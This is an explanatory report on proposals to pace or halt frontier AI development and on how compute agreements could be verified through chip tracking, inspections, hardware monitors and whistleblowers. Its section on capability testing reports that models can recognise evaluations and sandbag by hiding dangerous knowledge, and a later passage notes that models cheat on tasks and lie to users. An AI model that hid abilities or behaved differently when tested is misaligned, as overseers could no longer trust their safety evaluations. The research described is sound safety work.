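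In September, Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh notes that safety and security work is exempt and that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into it. It has also postponed its next model's pre-training (the long first stage of training) from November to at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is much less than Amodei recommends, and presents this as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies.

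Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes "even an extra year or two" of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

The waiting period would probably delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by less than a year. Lifland estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

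| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fully automates AI research** (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| **AI can do nearly all white-collar work** (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| **Superintelligence** (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates aren't independent, since both come from versions of the same model, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. But Gould and Bostock's figure would have to be almost three times too low for a 60-day wait to cause a delay of even one year. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's postponed pre-training causes an even shorter delay, of two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues.

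A limit on research compute might achieve more. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would require companies to disclose how they divide their compute, have auditors check the figures, and cap the share used for capabilities research. In their illustration, this share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use the time to negotiate a more durable agreement.

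Their colleague Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, explains why the group distrusts Amodei's alternative, which would let a company continue whenever it can argue convincingly that its model is safe. Someone has to judge that argument, and nobody yet knows what a good one would look like for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models because so much money is at stake. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. These are good reasons not to rely on such arguments alone, but a compute cap also has a weakness, because it slows a careful company as much as a careless one.

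The source of the compute for safety research may also matter. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the risk by at most one percentage point more. This seems to contradict Larsen and Dean, who would give customers more compute, but Gan's model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it rules out a long slowdown by assumption. The remaining risk is also very large in both cases.

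OpenAI's principles, *People must remain in control of the future*, were published on the same day as Amodei's plan. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", and would let developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, but Parekh found no waiting period, enforcement or role for government in the text, so OpenAI would apparently decide for itself when its safeguards were sufficient.

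Politicians who worry about China object to any slowdown. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that America's real advantage is its nine times as much AI compute as China, which it would keep during a slowdown. More chips allow more experiments and, increasingly, more AI workers. Parrack also considers how this could go wrong, for instance if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs apart, or if export controls failed.

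### A halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) already proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a much more detailed draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

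- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. An H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Governments locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory.
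- Researchers may not work on making general-purpose AI more capable, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to check.

People could keep using existing models and building specialised ones, such as those for self-driving cars. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions at first, and eventually other countries might disrupt their AI projects. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving the problem of controlling AI. Scher and colleagues think this might take decades.

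The case for stopping early is that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h would not make this safe, and he thinks Anthropic has offered to slow only to 85 km/h.

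The metaphor assumes that the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei thinks researchers learn more with each model they study, in which case slowing development is better than halting it. So the disagreement is largely about whether building and studying stronger models improves people's ability to control them faster than it increases the danger. Scher and colleagues doubt that it does, pointing out that companies still can't stop current models from cheating on tasks or lying to users, which should be much easier than controlling stronger ones.

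Amodei objects to a halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and because it would give up AI's great benefits. Scher and colleagues concede much of this, including the loss of America's lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They also accept that tracking chips and watching researchers could help a repressive government, but argue that the present race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

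Balakrishnan objects that a halt comes too late. The reasons he gave, superpower rivalry and commercial incentives, show that a halt is difficult, as it was in 2023, but not that it would no longer work. Governments change their minds about what is possible after a big enough shock, and the draft could be introduced in stages, starting with measures that build confidence.

The draft may also have become less adequate over time for a more technical reason. Scher and colleagues wrote that it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that AI able to automate much of AI research would call for controls on running models too. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A treaty signed now might therefore need these intrusive controls, which Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

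### How a compute threshold works

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, the operations each can do per second, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it achieves 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data, it does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

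| Training compute (FLOP) | What it marks | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring begins under the draft treaty | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | The draft treaty's ban begins | 290 |
| 10²⁵ | Extra duties begin under the EU's AI Act | 2,900 |
| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law on frontier AI begins to apply | 29,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) | 145,000 |

Above the EU's threshold, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". It doesn't ban the model, but the developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Grok 4 was trained with about 50 times as much compute as this threshold, and about 500 times as much as the draft treaty would allow. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so there is no firm figure for the largest training run of 2026. If the largest runs had kept growing fourfold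 a year after Grok 4, they would have reached about 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December.

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers know before they start training whether the rule applies to them. The threshold also exempts nearly all universities and small companies.

### Why a fixed number decays

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Over three years that is a 27-fold fall, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to 3.7 × 10²³ to cover equally capable models. A 100-day training run at the new threshold would need about 107 chips instead of 2,900. If AI's help doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, to ninefold a year, the threshold would have to fall 729-fold over the same three years, and four chips would be enough.

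The same arithmetic explains the draft treaty's unpopular ban on research. Sixteen unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so today the limit on chips supports the limit on training. But if research cut the compute needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, after three years the same chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model in 67 days. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

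Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a stronger model's output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by its much larger R1 model, and the small models became far better at mathematics and programming. The compute used to train R1 would not count towards the small models' totals unless the rules required it.

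A threshold for training also misses compute that developers use later. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, models have given better answers when they have more time to reason, and a company can run thousands of copies together. Anyone who downloads openly released weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can also add abilities with a little extra training, and a new limit won't remove the copies already in circulation.

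A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, many of them well behind the frontier. Lowering the threshold every year would bring in still more developers. A compute threshold therefore works best as a first filter for finding models that need a closer look. The EU uses it this way. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can add a smaller model that looks dangerous.

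### Measuring what a model can do

A capability threshold has to describe an ability precisely enough to test. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for example, rated a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one. Testers can ask a model to solve laboratory problems, or compare novices who have its help with a group who don't. To test hacking ability, they can have the model attack a simulated network.

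Test results depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails with a simple prompt may succeed with better tools, more time or a little extra training, so a developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything, by making little effort. This is a good reason to use outside testers, such as government institutes or METR. They need deep access to the model, and their tests need to run on secure computers, since the attack on Hugging Face began as a test.

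A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues showed that models told to hide dangerous knowledge could do badly on questions about it while answering others normally. Those models were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that models would choose to hide knowledge.

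Suppose, hypothetically, that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. About 2% of the models that pass are then dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and hide what they can do, the test catches only 45% of them, and that share rises to about 12%.

A failed safety test is much more informative than a passed one. A model that designs a weapon has shown that it can, whereas one that doesn't may be unable or unwilling. Testers can reduce this doubt about its ability by training the model to do its best at the task. It is harder to find out how a model would behave when it believes nobody is watching. Testers can make their tests more realistic, examine the model's internal workings, and compare test results with records of real use. Until these methods improve, regulators should treat a pass as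 provisional and keep monitoring the model.

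## Checking that countries keep the rules

Governments are unlikely to limit their own AI developers unless they can tell whether a rival is doing the same. In the earlier two-state game, even a worried government did better to race unless it was confident enough that its rival would hold back. That confidence would have to come from verification, the methods by which one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. No treaty yet lets foreign inspectors into AI data centres. But inspectors have visited nuclear plants since the 1960s and chemical factories since the 1990s, and AI negotiators can learn from the failures and successes of those inspections.

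### How nuclear inspectors work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. These checks, known as nuclear safeguards, are meant to detect in time if a country diverts enough material for a bomb. The IAEA puts that amount at 8 kg of plutonium.

Each country first declares its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. The plants then keep accounts of the material. Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and sends out 35 kg. It should then hold 105 kg. If the operator can find only 104.6 kg, inspectors have to judge whether normal measurement error could explain the missing 0.4 kg.

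Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. When inspectors arrive, they compare the plant's books with the government's reports, count the containers, and weigh and measure a random sample.

Records of nuclear material are less reliable at very large plants. If a plant separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, its records could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. At such plants the IAEA depends more on cameras and on inspectors who are always on site.

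Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it all in place. But Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection when it thought its information was insufficient (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026), but it had never used this power to search for undeclared sites. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them the right to look anywhere.

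The IAEA's governing board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs for particles that reveal what a plant has processed. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, although Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

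Laboratory analysis can expose a false declaration even when a country's records look consistent. In 1992, samples the IAEA took in North Korea suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea then refused a special inspection. The safeguards had worked in that they showed other governments something was wrong, but they could not make North Korea stop.

### Chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons do not

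The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watched member states destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical factories, which, like AI companies, are mostly private and have many trade secrets. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member state at short notice, but none ever has. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, yet investigators later found that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

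AMC Insights (2026) proposes a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids and chip exports before anyone visited a site. The proposal also warns against copying the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which drives away experienced staff. A more serious difference is that AI's capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons have changed so little that the inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work.

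The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The secret Soviet programme that broke it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but did not grasp the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

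Countries spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defence laboratories. Both objections also apply to AI, where inspectors need to be able to detect violations without learning enough to copy the model.

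### What an AI inspector would have to establish

Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's method to AI. Companies and governments would declare their large groups of AI chips and what they use them for, and inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

1. The chips really did the declared work.
2. That work follows the rules.
3. Chips in known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

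A country that wants to cheat will do so where the checks are weakest. If inspectors had a 94% chance of catching a violation in a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the country would use a hidden one. The chance of catching it would then be about 20%, and spending more on inspecting known data centres would not raise that chance.

The EU, the United States and China already require some developers to document their models' abilities, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that such reports do not replace outside checks. A developer risks little by filing a false report if nobody checks it against other evidence.

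Arms control offers a precedent for checking one fact without revealing others. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They used an X-ray machine that showed just enough of each missile to tell a permitted type from a banned one. Much of the research on AI verification is an attempt to build an equivalent for computers.

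### Finding and counting the chips

A chip registry would list where each AI chip is and who owns it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose starting the registry with declarations. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Meanwhile, governments would track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because few factories make the chips, while many kinds of building can house them.

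*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site visits by inspectors as ready to use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Video can replace some visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes guided tours in which a remote auditor tells someone in the data centre where to point the camera. It classes this method as relatively established but relatively invasive.

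A registry reveals how much compute each country has and where it is, which would help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The information in a registry is also much less useful to a competitor than a model's weights or training code.

Chips could also report their own location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds cannot be more than about 200 km away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. This method works only if the chip can keep its digital signing key secret. Scher and Thiergart think most chips need better protection before governments can rely on it.

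The United States may build such a system for reasons of its own. The proposed Chip Security Act would make companies verify that exported AI chips stay where they are allowed to be. The Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported in July that the bill was likely to be included in the Senate's annual defence legislation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* stresses that the text rules out requiring a "kill switch" that could disable chips remotely.

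Critics warn that location checks on chips could create new security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Officials insisted that it was secure, but a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in 1994. The critics also doubt that location checks would work reliably on a large scale.

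Export checks would give engineers a chance to find such flaws before a treaty depended on the technology. But the law is meant to keep chips away from China, so the Chinese government may not trust the same mechanism when the US government presents it as a tool for cooperation.

### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector can count 50,000 chips in a data centre without learning whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues propose three technical ways to find out: features inside the chips, devices on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like electricity use.

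The first relies on two security features. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software can keep a signed record of what the chip does. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their data without showing the data to each other. An inspector could use this to test a company's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the company.

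Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute used it. Each side inspected the code in advance and kept its own data private. This shows that the idea works between organisations that want to cooperate. Baker and colleagues expect that hackers could break current versions, and a government would also have to trust whoever made the chips. China would have to trust Nvidia to report honestly to America's rivals as well as its friends, and the United States would have to trust Huawei in the same way.

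Devices on the cables avoid some of this problem because inspectors can add them to existing chips. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed one that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. It would turn all passing data into "hashes", short digital fingerprints from which nobody can reconstruct the original. Inspectors would get only the hashes, and the company would keep the data.

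Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. The company would have to feed the matching data into a sealed computer, which would repeat the declared work and report only whether the results agreed. If a share p of the records is false, checking m of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. Random checks therefore usually catch large violations but can easily miss tiny ones. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many billions of records there are. If one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding one.

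Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, though they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The engineering firm Amodo Design already has hardware running. Its pilot, described in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, combines cable monitoring with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, which is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. *Network Traffic Hashing* reports the firm's measurements of how fast ordinary equipment can hash the traffic.

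It may be sensible to check the use of finished models first. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends this because methods for checking training are not ready. Until they are, inspectors would examine a model only after it had been trained, so they could miss dangers that arise during development.

Sensors provide a cruder check on the total by estimating how much work the chips did, which inspectors compare with what the company declared. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, each doing about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. In 30 days it can supply 300,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm the use of only 285,000, the other 15,000 could have supplied about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is half the limit in the draft treaty for a halt, so the unconfirmed total would reach the limit after two months.

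A 5% error would therefore make the strictest proposed rule impossible to check at this site, though it would hardly matter for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. The plutonium plant has the same problem. Sensors reveal very little about a company's methods, but someone still has to repeat part of the declared work to confirm that it used as much compute as the company says.

### A limit on traffic between chips

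Inspectors could learn even less about a company's work if they measured only how much data its chips exchange. Companies train large models by running many copies on different data and combining the results after each step. Copies that only answer users don't need to communicate with one another. A cap on traffic between groups of chips should therefore prevent large training runs while still allowing the company to serve customers.

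Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared the network traffic needed to train DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, with the traffic needed to answer users. The updates after one training step total about 1.3 trillion bytes, at two bytes per weight. A group of chips that sends and receives that much every ten seconds handles roughly 270 billion bytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering users might produce 10,000 tokens (pieces of words) per chip per second, or about 1.4 million bytes per second at two bytes per token. Training therefore needs more than 100,000 times as much traffic.

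They then built a small version with two machines, each containing two older Nvidia chips. Training sent 2 to 3 billion bytes per second between the machines, while answering text questions averaged about 10,000. Generating images, the hardest permitted task to accommodate, peaked at 700,000 bytes per second, below the proposed cap of one million. Loading a model onto the chips briefly exceeded the cap, so a real system would need an exception for that.

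The results are encouraging, but they come from only four chips, far fewer than a data centre uses. The method also depends on training continuing to need so much communication, which researchers are trying to reduce for commercial reasons. A traffic cap can't show whether the model answering users is a permitted one, so it suits a rule against new training much better than a rule about which models a company may use.

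Lucid Computing, a startup, has published a similar design for racks of 72 chips in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Amodo Design reports that Lucid also runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results are more useful than a demonstration by the equipment's builders.

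### What people know

The other three layers that Baker and colleagues describe depend on people. Staff can report violations, inspectors can interview staff, and intelligence agencies can look for evidence without asking permission. All three methods are available now. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example of how much one defector can reveal.

A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people know about it. If each person who knew had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a violation known to 200 people would have an 87% chance of being reported that year, compared with 18% for one known to 20. But people don't decide independently, and a government that threatens their families can silence all of them together. Biopreparat kept its secret for about 15 years despite its size.

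An agreement could improve these odds by offering whistleblowers rewards, secure ways to report and safety abroad. The US Senate took a step in this direction on chip smuggling when it passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act without objection on 20 May 2026, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists cash awards, confidentiality and protection from retaliation among the bill's terms. The House of Representatives had not yet acted at that point. The bill concerns American export law, so it would not protect an engineer in Beijing who reported a forbidden training run.

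Interviews can expose contradictions between employees' accounts, but they can also reveal trade secrets, so the parties would have to agree on which subjects inspectors may raise. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can search for sites that a country never declared. Convincing anyone else is difficult because publishing the evidence may reveal its source. Agencies can also be wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya uses this case as a warning against treating ambiguous technical signs as proof of cheating.

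| Method | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry** | Who owns the chips and where they are | Can start with declarations; self-reporting chips need better security | Amount and location of compute |
| **Data-centre inspection** | Whether declared chips are present | Ready, but labour-intensive | Layout and equipment |
| **Features inside chips** | Which software, model and data the chips used | Partly available; not secure enough against states | Few if secure, everything if not |
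| **Cable monitoring and repeated work** | Whether the chips did what the company declared | Small pilots | Few if the sealed computer is secure |
| **Power and other sensors** | Whether declared work adds up to the total | Needs research | Rough patterns of use |
| **Traffic caps** | Whether chips could be training a large model together | Small prototypes | Volume of traffic |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Almost any violation that staff know of | Ready, with uncertain results | Whatever staff disclose |
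| **National intelligence** | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use for other purposes | Potentially anything |

### Buying time with access

The methods ready now mostly require inspectors to enter the building or talk to staff. Methods that would reveal less to inspectors need more development. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one kind of secure monitor for existing chips would take less than two years to design and test, but that most approaches needed years of research. They point out that more access can often substitute for missing technology. Two governments in a hurry could therefore let inspectors stay permanently in each other's data centres, as at Votkinsk, and later replace some of the inspectors with devices.

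Cankaya's proposed monitoring system uses ordinary parts, could go into existing data centres, and should ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. It would still need people or cameras to watch who enters and what they touch, because nobody knows how to make equipment fully tamper-proof against a capable state. He suggests inspection teams with members from different backgrounds, who would also watch each other.

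A large system would also produce false alarms. If inspectors checked a million records a day and one honest record in 100,000 failed because of a computer fault, they would get ten false alarms a day. Treating each one as a violation would destroy the agreement, but dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off violations as faults. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either malfunction or intent.

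### How many sites to inspect

Inspectors don't need to visit every data centre if nobody can predict which ones they will choose. Suppose there are N declared sites, k of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n at random. The number of ways to choose n sites is C(N, n), and the number of ways to choose n without including a violator is C(N − k, n). So the chance of catching at least one violator is

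1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n).

The table assumes 1,000 declared sites and inspectors who always recognise a violation.

| Sites breaking the rules | 100 inspections | 250 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 25% |
| **3** | 27% | 58% |
| **10** | 65% | 94% |

Inspectors who visit a tenth of the sites at random have roughly a two-in-three chance of catching a country that cheats at ten sites, but they will probably miss one that cheats at a single site. One large data centre may be enough to train a frontier AI model, so inspectors should visit the largest sites every time and choose at random among the rest.

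Inspections are never perfect. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the violations at the sites they visit, 100 visits have about a 57% chance of catching at least one of the ten violators. Repeating the inspections raises the chance of detection by more than these misses lower it. If perfect inspections cover a new random sample of 100 sites every quarter, the chance of catching at least one of ten persistent violators within a year is almost 99%. But a training run may last only 100 days, and would then face only one or two rounds of inspections. Cameras and cable monitors are valuable partly because they record what happens between visits.

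Inspectors can deter cheating even if their chance of catching it is well below 100%. Cankaya explains that cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. With a 65% chance, the loss has to be a little over one and a half times the gain. With a 10% chance, it has to be more than ten times the gain, and a penalty that large would be hard to impose if the gain is a decisive lead in AI.

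### The sites nobody declared

The formula covers only the N sites on the list. If a country declares 1,000 compliant data centres and breaks the rules in one it did not declare, k is zero, and so is the chance of catching the violation, even if inspectors visit all 1,000. Inspections failed in this way in Iraq before 1991.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for checking AI agreements and finds that the proposals focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think detecting hidden sites will be the first part of the system to fail as dangerous AI needs fewer chips. Small data centres are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer potential whistleblowers and leave fewer public records.

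They use Epoch AI's figures to show how much outsiders already know. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China as a whole and almost 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. It has located the buildings for only 15% of the total, through a survey of large data centres that uses permits, company documents and satellite images.

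These results come from a small research group working from public sources, and governments could compel companies to disclose much more. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Even 290,000 H100s would be enough for ten simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each.

Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate with roughly 10,000 H100s. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 H100s, so satellites could detect it. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold in a year, an equally capable model would need fewer than 10,000 the following year, and satellites might miss it. The draft treaty for a halt would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which is far too small for satellites to find. Checking compliance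 with that rule would require informants and good records of where the chips went.

Tracking new chips would at least keep the problem from growing. Once every new chip goes straight from the factory to a monitored site, inspectors only have to look for chips made before the agreement. Old chips eventually wear out, though better algorithms make the surviving ones more useful. Governments that start counting early will have fewer missing chips to find, even if they haven't yet decided what limits to adopt.

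### Whether software is too unlike uranium

Sceptics doubt that the nuclear comparison can support an AI treaty. Experts from different countries can measure the same sample of uranium and get the same answer, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that there is no similar way to detect harmful results from AI in advance. Researchers who study models' internal workings have not produced evidence that the whole field would accept.

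AI also differs from nuclear weapons in that people can copy a trained model in minutes, while a country that wants a second bomb has to produce more material. Enriched uranium has a few well-known uses, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that computing power is much more dual-use. The same chips can train a chatbot, forecast the weather or develop a weapon. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge weaknesses in model tests, and these would remain even if nobody cheated.

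Defenders of verification reply that inspectors can track hardware instead of software, because its supply chain has several bottlenecks. ASML has a monopoly on chip-printing machines, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the final packaging of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could monitor all new production and, in the worst case, stop it or cut the power to a data centre whose activities nobody could explain.

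This is a strong reply for large training runs, which need tens of thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Nobody can copy those in minutes. The nuclear case was also less clear-cut than sceptics suggest. Uranium plants are dual-use too, as the planners of 1946 recognised, yet later inspectors caught many discrepancies.

The reply is much weaker for a finished model that runs on a few chips, because a registry cannot show who has a copy. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep a model's weights inside monitored data centres, but this is impossible once a developer has published them. For military AI, the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed checks on mobile devices such as weapons, because armies would have to show rivals what their equipment can do.

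For data centres, the same study finds that even under pessimistic assumptions, governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could check AI development and use within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust to repeat calculations privately. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) similarly argues that, with preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. It recommends building an incomplete system early, so that governments can quickly close the gaps if they later want a treaty.

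Both rivals could take part in some of this preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. As *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* points out, China already accepts IAEA inspections at some civilian nuclear plants, so foreign inspectors in China would not be entirely new.

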